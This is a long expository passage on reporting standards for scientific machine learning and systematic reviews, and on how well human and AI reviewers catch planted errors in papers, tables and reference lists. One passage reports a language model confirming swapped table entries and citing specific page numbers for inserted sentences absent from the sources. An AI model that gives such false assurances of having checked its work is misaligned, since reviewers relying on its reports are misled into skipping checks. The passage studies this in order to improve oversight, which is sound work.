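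## Reporting standards and rules of responsibility

Many of the errors described so far would be easier to catch if authors reported how they had used and tested their tools. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a surrogate's test cases came from the same simulation as its training data, or how many of a language model's exclusions people rechecked. Several groups have therefore set out what authors should document. The standards for simulation are voluntary, but four organisations have agreed on conditions for authors who publish systematic reviews with them.

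### Sixteen recommendations for simulation

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) adapts the rules that engineers developed for solvers over several decades. It makes 16 recommendations in four stages.

| Stage | What authors should do |
|---|---|
| Problem definition (1–4) | State the model's purpose and the prior knowledge behind it; specify the conditions for testing and for use; choose the outputs that matter; justify the type of model |
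| Verification (5–6) | Test the code on simple problems with known answers; measure accuracy on realistic benchmarks |
| Validation (7–9) | Fit unknown inputs to observations; compare predictions with independent observations; estimate every source of uncertainty |
| Continuous credibility building (10–16) | Document the data, their processing and the choice of network settings; measure how much results vary between training runs; test and release the software; compare the model with alternatives at full cost; explain its predictions |

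The validation stage applies mainly to papers that make a claim about a real system. The rest applies to every paper, including those that only present a new method.

Specifying the conditions for testing and for use is difficult. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of a surrogate for the flow of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Its developers would first test it on idealised ice sheets with simple solutions. They would then fit the unknown friction under the glacier to measured surface speeds, and check the result against the recent movement of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float. Finally, they would predict how much ice the glacier will lose by 2100. The problem gets harder at each step while the data get scarcer, and there are no data for 2100. A paper that describes all four sets of conditions lets readers judge how far the final prediction goes beyond the evidence.

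Verification is especially difficult for neural networks. To verify a conventional solver, an engineer can choose a solution in advance, put it into the equations to find the forces that would produce it, and run the code with those forces. Halving the grid spacing should then cut the error by a known factor, which is four for a common class of methods. If the error only halves with one of these methods, the code may contain a bug.

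For most neural networks, the rate at which error falls with more data or a larger network is unknown. No general rule specifies how a network should grow as its training data increase, and its error often levels off because training settles on an imperfect solution. A disappointing result could therefore come from a bug or from the method itself. Jakeman and colleagues recommend retraining the network on different samples and from different random starts, and reporting how much the error varies. They also suggest generating artificial data from a network with known weights and checking whether a network trained on those data can reproduce the original's predictions. They consider the usual test on held-out data insufficient because it doesn't show how the error changes with more data or a larger network.

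Under the recommendation on uncertainty, authors should carry numerical error, uncertain inputs, limited training data, imperfect training and the difference between the model and reality through to the final prediction. The error bar from a Gaussian process is therefore usually not enough by itself. Jakeman and colleagues concede that the difference between model and reality is hard to estimate, because experiments rarely cover all the conditions of use. They therefore leave it to the people who will rely on the model to judge how much error is acceptable, even when the report is complete.

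### Checking a surrogate for lift and drag

Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) had already carried out many of these checks in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, following a 2009 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The NACA 0012 is a symmetric wing section that engineers often use as a test case. The team trained a neural network to predict its lift and drag coefficients from the Reynolds number and the angle at which the wing meets the air. The training data came from solver runs at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million and angles from −10 to 10 degrees.

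They then compared the predictions with wind-tunnel measurements and estimated how much of the difference could come from known sources of uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | How the team estimated it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's grid | Repeated the runs on finer grids | Generally below 0.001 for drag and 0.01 for lift |
| Wind-tunnel measurements | Used the variation between repeated measurements near zero angle | 0.0002 for drag, 0.004 for lift |
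| Network training | Trained the network 100 times and compared the largest prediction with the average | Nearly always below 10% |
| Solver inputs, such as the turbulence of the incoming air | Not estimated, for lack of time and resources | Unknown |

The grid estimate uses the results f₁, f₂ and f₃ from a fine, a medium and a coarse grid, each with half the spacing of the next. The rate at which the results converge is

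p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln 2,

and the uncertainty is

F |f₂ − f₁| / (2ᵖ − 1).

The safety factor F is 1.25 if p is within 10% of the rate that theory predicts and 3 otherwise, which penalises a solver that does not converge as expected. Suppose theory predicts p = 2 and the drag coefficients are 0.0092, 0.0084 and 0.0082 from coarse to fine. The differences are 0.0008 and 0.0002, so p = 2 and the uncertainty is about 0.00008. If the coarse result were 0.0088 instead, p would be 1 and the uncertainty would be 0.0006, about seven times as large, even though the two finer results are unchanged.

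The team combined the sources as

U = √(U_grid² + U_input² + U_exp² + U_surr²).

If a prediction differs from the measurement by E, the model's own error should lie between E − U and E + U, where U is the root sum square of the uncertainties from other sources. Suppose a network overestimates drag by 0.0012, and the grid, experiment and training contribute uncertainties of 0.0005, 0.0002 and 0.0004. Then U ≈ 0.0007 and the model's error lies between about 0.0005 and 0.0019, which suggests that the model itself is wrong. Leaving out a source of uncertainty can change this conclusion. If the solver's inputs contributed another 0.001, for example, U would rise to 0.0012 and the model's error could be zero.

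Kirsch and colleagues found that the error was below 20% over most of the range and generally too large for their estimated uncertainties to explain. The surrogate's error closely followed the solver's, so most of it came from the solver. On held-out solver runs, the surrogate's typical error was only about 0.0006 for lift and 0.0002 for drag. Reporting only this test would have made the surrogate look far more accurate than it was.

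The uncertainty bands missed many of the wind-tunnel measurements, probably in part because they left out the solver's inputs. The team also tested the network at a Reynolds number of 4 million, for which it had no training runs, and found it about as accurate as elsewhere. They concluded that it should be similarly accurate for any prediction between training points, but one intermediate Reynolds number in a smooth range is limited evidence for that. They did not test the network outside its training range. Some solver runs failed to converge at steeper angles, where the air begins to separate from the wing and lift becomes harder to predict.

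### What three reporting forms would reveal

Semenova, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *SMRS*, proposed a Surrogate Model Reporting Standard, under which researchers report their main choices in designing and testing a surrogate, whatever type of model they use. An earlier version, Semenova's *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI* (2025), applied a reporting form of this kind to 20 published studies. One of the surrogates predicted storm surges at 94,013 locations from 645 simulated storms. The completed form shows that its developers held out whole landscapes for testing, which is a demanding test, but gave no uncertainty estimate. Semenova found that most of the 20 studies chose training points by basic or improvised methods, and few estimated uncertainty.

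*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a checklist for all science based on machine learning. Nineteen researchers from computing, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences developed it by consensus. Its 32 questions range from the aim of the study to the limits of its conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets are narrower, because authors use them only to rule out each kind of data leakage.

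The table shows what each form would add for a reader of the airfoil study.

| Form | What a reader would learn | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate Model Reporting Standard | That the training runs cover only three Reynolds numbers, and how the team trained and tested the network | Data leakage and the cost of the solver runs, which the early form did not ask about |
| REFORMS | Whether others could repeat the study, how the team guarded against leakage, and where the results may not apply | Whether the solver's grid was fine enough |
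| Model info sheet | Whether the test angles lie so close to training angles that the test is easy | How accurate the solver is |

The info sheet would be useful here because the team chose its test angles at random, so many of them probably had close neighbours in the training data. The results at a Reynolds number of 4 million are a harder test. But none of the three forms focuses on the solver's own error, the study's main finding. Readers would learn about that error from the verification and validation checks.

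### Rules for systematic reviews

The main guidance for literature work is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Its three papers cover recommendations for each role, building and testing tools, and choosing and using them. Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the RAISE group began with a survey that drew 164 responses, published a first version in September 2024 and expanded it in summer 2025.

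RAISE asks review authors to take final responsibility for their work, report their use of AI and follow legal and ethical standards. It asks developers to publish how they tested a tool and where it performs poorly, and asks methodologists to evaluate tools impartially. Review authors answer for a tool's mistakes even if its developer withholds the test results they need to judge it properly.

In November 2025, four organisations turned these recommendations into a position for their own authors. They were Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews social policy, JBI, which specialises in health care, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, set out four main requirements:

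- Responsibility: authors answer for the content, methods and findings of the review, including the decision to use AI and its effects.
- Justification: authors must show that the tool will not undermine the review's conclusions. They can cite earlier evaluations, preferably on similar topics, and may also need to test the tool on their own review.
- Human oversight: people must oversee the use of AI.
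- Disclosure: authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement.

The disclosure rule covers study selection, data extraction, bias assessment, the pooling of results and text that summarises the strength of the evidence. It applies even if a person makes the final decision. Using a model to suggest excluding a trial falls under the rule, but using one to correct spelling generally does not. For each use, authors should give the tool's name, version and date, its purpose, the evidence that it works, its limitations and any interest they have in the tool. Where practical, they should also publish the prompts and outputs.

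Flemyng and colleagues see benefits as well as risks in AI. They cite a trial in which a single person screening abstracts missed 13% of relevant studies, and suggest using AI as a second reviewer. If a tool missed 10% of relevant studies, independently of the person's mistakes, and the team kept every study that either selected, the team would miss only 1.3%. The actual figure would probably be higher, because a vague abstract can mislead both the person and the tool.

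Oversight is the vaguest requirement, since the statement does not specify how many outputs people must check. A team that rereads every exclusion and one that rereads 1% of them could both claim to oversee the tool. The statement's template for describing AI use in a review protocol also has no separate entry for oversight. The version that Thomas and Hair presented in 2026 adds one, where authors describe how they reviewed, checked or overrode the tool's outputs.

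The 2026 presentation also explains how to choose a tool. Authors consider its purpose, training and test data, measured performance, how open its developer is, and whether they have the skills to use it. They then decide whether to use it, use it with extra safeguards, or reject it. They should test tools for screening and data extraction within their own review, and a person should check any drafted text or translated search queries.

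Neither document sets a minimum recall for screening, and Thomas and Hair say that the field has not agreed on one. A rule that a tool must perform "well enough" is hard to enforce without such a number. But a fixed minimum would be laborious to apply, because testing a tool's recall takes a lot of manual screening when relevant records are rare.

RAISE has continued to change. The joint statement drew on version 2.1, which was still in development in September 2025, and tells authors to use the latest version. A session on updated guidance took place in April 2026, according to the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). The academies were revising their own standards for systematic reviews, and Thomas and Hair proposed adding the same four requirements.

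### Binding rules and penalties

A recommendation becomes binding when someone who controls publication or funding adopts it. Jakeman and colleagues ask journal editors to include the paper's recommendations in submission guidelines and funders to require plans for verification and validation, but they cannot compel either group to do so. The joint statement has more force because the four organisations run the journals in which these reviews appear. It permits AI use only if there is evidence that the tool is sound, though it sets no specific penalty for authors who break the rules.

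The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added guidance on AI in 2023. Under this guidance, authors should disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper, may not list a chatbot as an author, and remain responsible for what it wrote, including the citations. The preprint server arXiv adopted a similar policy that year. In October 2025, its computer science section also stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because language models had made them easy to produce.

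Some rules carry penalties. For its 2026 meeting, the machine-learning conference ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and warned that it could reject without review any paper that broke its rules. The US National Institutes of Health announced in July 2025 that it would not consider grant applications substantially developed by AI. If it discovers such use after awarding a grant, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation and suspend or end the funding.

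These rules make clear that authors are responsible for a fabricated reference, whichever tool wrote it. But a penalty deters authors only if they expect someone to apply it, and publishers had so far acted on very few of the affected papers in the *Lancet* study.

### Objections and compliance

One objection to reporting standards is that they create work. In the airfoil study, the team ran the solver on several grids and trained the network 100 times, but lacked the time to study the solver's inputs. Authors also have many guidelines to choose from. *AI in Healthcare* describes a review that found 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI, 12 of them for particular medical fields, and no universal high-quality standard.

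Much of the documentation takes little extra effort, since a team already knows which solver runs it used and which model version screened its papers. Additional tests take more, and it makes sense to require more of them when an error would do more harm. Jakeman and colleagues consider their recommendations most important in fields such as aerospace, nuclear engineering and medicine. Semenova proposes that researchers adopt a standard in steps and keep the specialised parts that their field needs. She also acknowledges that academic incentives favour quick publication. Her example of a successful voluntary standard, a set of principles for sharing data, became more widely adopted when funders required it, which suggests that advice alone will not change much.

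Critics can also object that authors will fill in a form without improving their work. Even an honest answer can mislead. The airfoil study could truthfully report that it had estimated the surrogate's uncertainty, although many of the measurements fell outside the error bars. Requiring the share of measurements inside the error bars would reveal the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that authors can make false claims on a model info sheet, deliberately or through lack of expertise, and that readers often need the code and data to check them.

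Commercial use of a standard's name creates a similar risk. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* explains how the company's software fits the April 2026 version of RAISE and refers to "RAISE-compliant" reviews. The company states that this is its own interpretation and that RAISE has not endorsed it. Readers who see the label should still look for results from testing the software on a similar review.

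Standards can become outdated as tools change. Frequent revision helps, but a review that takes a year may start under one version of RAISE and finish under another, and the developer may replace the language model in the meantime. Recording the model version and date lets readers see which model was used. Authors who switch to a newer model still need to repeat their tests, because the record does not show that it performs as well. In simulation, Semenova argues that a standard can stay useful if it assesses how well a surrogate performs and leaves the choice of method open.

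There is little evidence on compliance, and most of the figures describe what authors did before these standards appeared. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 highly cited papers that used machine learning in environmental research. Only 19.6% used a formal method to choose the model's settings, another 25.7% used trial and error, and 37.8% did not compare their model with any other machine-learning model. Madeyski and colleagues found similar gaps in published tests of screening tools. These results show that many papers leave out information the standards call for. To find out whether the standards help, researchers would need to compare papers from journals that enforce them with papers from similar journals that do not, checking the papers' results as well as their reporting forms.

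## Whether reviewers and automated checkers find the errors

Reporting rules help only if someone uses the reported details to catch mistakes. Researchers measure how well reviewers and automated checkers do this by planting known errors in papers or tables and counting how many each finds.

### Human reviewers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, in which they randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to one of two kinds of training or to none. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, the team planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

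Training reviewers made little difference. A Cochrane review of ten studies also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. But few trials measure detection directly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 trials, only two of which used manuscripts with added errors.

If three reviewers each independently find 30% of the errors, together they find about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same things. In the *BMJ* trial, the error reviewers spotted most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

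These were medical papers. What a reviewer of a simulation paper can check depends on what the authors supply.

| Material supplied | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Text and figures | Units, arithmetic, whether the baseline was equally accurate, whether test cases resemble training cases |
| Test data and predictions | The reported error, and near-duplicates of training cases if the training data are included |
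| The trained surrogate | Its speed, and whether it obeys symmetries and conservation laws on new inputs |
| Solver input files | Whether the geometry, boundary conditions and settings match the text |
| The solver and computing time | The surrogate's error on a case of the reviewer's choice |

The text alone can reveal some serious faults. Suppose a paper reports air moving at 50 metres per second, cells 1 millimetre wide and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The air crosses five cells in each step (50 × 0.0001 / 0.001 = 5). Simple explicit solvers generally become unstable above about one cell per step, so either a number is wrong or the authors used another kind of solver and should say so. Outside chemists found many of the A-Lab's problems from published figures. But without the input files and raw output, a reviewer cannot tell whether the solver ran with the stated settings or whether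 the authors left out failed runs.

### How FLAWS tests language models

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, built a large planted-error test for language models from papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. They used two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, to insert the errors:

1. The model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages to introduce an error that undermines the claim.
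3. A fresh copy of the model discards errors that are invalid or too easy.
4. Another copy searches the altered paper, and the team discards any error that it finds.
5. The team turns the altered source into a PDF and keeps one error per paper for each inserting model.

This left 713 altered papers. Each tested model read the PDF and returned up to ten passages that it suspected, with the most serious first. The scoring program compared these with the passages affected by the error. For passages of n₁ and n₂ words, the similarity is

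1 − D / max(n₁, n₂),

where D is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other. If both have 20 words and six differ, the similarity is 0.7. An error counted as found if the similarity exceeded 0.5 or if a language model judged that the passages matched.

| Model | Found with first passage | Found within three | Found within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
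| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT 5 returned about 8.5 passages per paper, so a person would have to read roughly 22 of them to find one planted error. Some of the other passages may have contained real mistakes.

The scoring seems reliable. It matched human judgement in 246 of the 253 cases where two annotators agreed, and people judged at least 90% of a sample of the planted errors to be valid. But the scores understate how well the models find ordinary errors, because the team removed errors that the model that planted them could find. For GPT 5, only 7% of the original errors passed the filters. A model also gets credit for pointing to the right passage, even if it misunderstands what is wrong there.

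### Results from newer models

Newer models do better on other planted-error tests, although none of these tests repeats FLAWS. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The table compares GPT-5.5, which received detailed instructions but no tools, with the team's system, Skepthical, which can run code, check algebra and read the cited papers.

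| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General, such as contradictions | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

Skepthical did better on astrophysics citations because it has a fixed step that retrieves each cited paper. Claude Code could also download papers but never did, and it found only 27% of the errors in these citations. In machine learning, the models' training apparently covered the literature well enough for them to reject many false claims without looking them up.

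Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report. With detailed instructions, it wrote programs to check the numbers and found 61%.

The team also counted false alarms by running the systems on unaltered papers. For GPT-5.5 on astrophysics, a shorter list of things to check raised detection from 61% to 69%, but it also raised the share of clearly false alarms from 3% to 17%. The shorter list would therefore look better in a test that counted only detected errors. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Language models made many of the judgements behind these figures, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

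Two other tests give similar detection rates. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 60% of them when it read each paper in one pass, and 72% when a program called OpenAIReview gave it one passage at a time, with a running summary of the definitions and claims so far. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71. It also made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, but Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

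These rates are far above the roughly 30% in the *BMJ* trial, but the papers and errors were different, so the comparison does not show that models are better reviewers than people. The rates may also overstate how often models find real errors. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions planted by a language model.

### Checking a table against its sources

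Reviewers can also use a language model to check extracted data. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, tried this in a scoping review, which maps the research on a broad topic. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten source documents and a table with deliberate errors, and told it to compare the two carefully.

| Deliberate error | Result |
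|---|---|
| Ten wrong publication dates | The model flagged one and confirmed nine |
| Seven wrong types of policy objective | It confirmed all seven |
| Entries swapped between rows and between columns, affecting 40 cells | It noticed none of the swaps |
| Four sentences from elsewhere | It flagged one and confirmed three |

The model cited page numbers when it confirmed the swapped entries. It also cited specific pages for two of the inserted sentences, although those sentences did not come from the documents. A page number suggests that the model has checked the entry against the source, so it could lead a reviewer to skip that check.

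When given the unaltered table, the model proposed 38 additions to the main findings, 8 of which the researchers thought might be useful.

Stewart-Evans and colleagues ran a small test of a 2024 model, using deliberately simple instructions and having it check five documents at a time. A newer model may do much better if a program makes it open the source for each entry. However, Claude Code did not download any cited papers, which shows that newer systems can still skip this step when it is optional.

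### Why citation checkers flag real papers

Few reviewers check reference lists thoroughly, so developers have built programs to do it. A typical checker extracts the title, authors, year and identifier from each reference, searches databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex, and flags the reference if no record matches well enough.

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified the references by hand and found 33 with problems, including invented works and wrong titles or identifiers.

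| Tool | Problem references found, out of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

A checker can flag a real work because it misreads the PDF, for instance by joining the title to the journal's name, or because the database it searches lacks the work or has an incomplete record of it. HalluCiteChecker searches only arXiv and two computing databases, so it may find no record of a medical article. Some checkers also fail when a database limits automated searches.

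These false alarms matter more in ordinary papers, where fabricated references are rare. Suppose 39 of 10,000 references are fabricated, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. At its measured rates, RefChecker would find about 38 of them but also flag about 5,050 real references, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be for fabricated references. Three documents are too few to establish these rates for papers in general, but they do show that a warning should lead to a manual search rather than an automatic rejection.

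Web addresses pose a similar problem, because many publishers block automated visitors. The link checker that Rao and colleagues built could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses. When the team opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% led to a live page or one that blocked automated access.

A correct warning helps only if whoever receives it acts on it. The small model GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the link checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

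### When two checkers miss the same errors

Using several checkers helps most when they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they fail on exactly the same errors, both miss 20%, and the second adds nothing. For checkers that miss fractions m₁ and m₂, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)],

where r is the correlation between their results. It is 0 if they fail independently. With two miss rates of 20% and r = 0.5, both checkers miss 12%.

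Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of the six systems on the astrophysics papers. For Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions, r was 0.27. Skepthical missed 29% of the errors and Claude Code missed 39%, so the formula implies that neither found about 17% of them. If the two had failed independently, that share would have been about 11%.

Combining more checkers widens the gap between the expected and actual share of errors that they all miss. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the six models running in OpenAIReview individually missed between 28% and 67% of the errors. If they had missed errors independently, all six would have missed the same error about 0.7% of the time. The actual figure was 16.7%, evidently because some errors were hard for all of them.

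Litvak's results suggest that omissions are one blind spot the systems share. All the systems together found 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. A missing statement leaves no faulty sentence for a checker to quote, so a form that asks about each item by name could make such gaps easier to notice. Litvak did not check every planted error by hand, so a few of the seven may have been unfair tests.

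Pooling comments from several systems also gives people more to read. The eleven systems in Litvak's main comparison made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper before anyone removed duplicates.

Independent checks can come from different sources or methods, as well as from different models. Two citation checkers that search the same databases will both flag a real book that those databases lack. Searching a library catalogue, doing a calculation or reading the original paper can catch errors that a second model with similar training would miss.

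### Whether people correct wrong output

Many rules for AI use rely on a person to catch the tool's mistakes. But the person may accept wrong output because it looks plausible or because the tool is usually right. Average accuracy is a poor test of this over-reliance. Suppose a person working alone gets 900 of 1,000 entries right, and a tool gets 950 right. If the person accepts all the tool's entries, accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, even though the person has corrected none of the tool's 50 mistakes. So the comparison described earlier, in which people extracted data slightly more accurately with Claude than without it, does not show how many of Claude's mistakes they caught.

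Satisfaction with reviews is no better a measure. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference, followed by an optional survey that drew 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey shows that respondents found the reviews useful, but readers who consider a review accurate may also be less inclined to check it.

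OpenAIReview's users gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike, and most of their complaints were about false alarms and trivial points. These votes give little information about wrong comments that users believed or errors that both users and the tool missed.

A more direct test is to plant errors in the tool's output and count how many the reviewer corrects. Suppose a team adds 20 wrong entries to a table and the reviewer corrects 12, or 60%. If the reviewer also corrects 30 of the tool's own errors, the tool probably made about 50, and about 20 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so about 7 to 53 of the tool's errors could remain. The estimate of remaining errors will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The team must remove any planted errors that the reviewer misses before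 using the table.

As another precaution, the person can extract some entries before seeing the tool's answers. This takes longer than approving suggestions, but the tool cannot influence the person's first answer.

### Choosing what to check

A team that cannot check everything can take a random sample or concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong. A random sample works better when errors are common. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* cites a project that compared 67 medical trials with their protocols and found that 58 reported different outcomes from those planned. Even ten random checks would reveal a problem that common, but they would probably find nothing if errors were rare.

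Suppose a tool produces 10,000 entries, 200 of them wrong, and each check takes three minutes. Suppose also that a warning signal, such as disagreement between two models, flags 1,000 entries that contain 120 of the errors. If checkers recognise every error in the entries they check, the expected results are as follows.

| Strategy | Checking time | Errors found | Errors left | Minutes per error found |
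|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 500 hours | 200 | 0 | 150 |
| Check 500 at random | 25 hours | 10 | 190 | 150 |
| Check the 1,000 flagged entries | 50 hours | 120 | 80 | 25 |
| Check the flagged entries and 300 others at random | 65 hours | About 123 | About 77 | 32 |

Ten errors in 500 random checks suggest an error rate between about 1% and 3.7%. Checking only the flagged entries corrects far more errors per hour but doesn't show how many remain in the unflagged ones. The combined strategy takes 15 more hours than checking the flagged entries alone and provides an estimate of that number. If the team found no errors among the 300 random entries, it could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the unflagged entries were wrong, which could still mean up to about 90 errors.

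The advantage of risk-based checking depends entirely on how well the warning signal predicts errors. If the signal is no better than chance, as in one of Lakshmanan and Chopra's bouncing-ball tests, checking the flagged outputs finds no more errors than checking the same number at random.

Checkers can miss errors even when they check every entry. If they recognise only 70% of the errors they look at, 60 of the 200 errors in the example would remain after 500 hours of checking. For important entries, such as the effect sizes that dominate a meta-analysis, a second person can extract the number independently.

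In simulation, checking one prediction may require a solver run that takes days or weeks, so a team may have time for only 20 random checks. If all 20 pass, the surrogate could still be wrong on as many as 14% of its predictions, since a surrogate with that error rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%).
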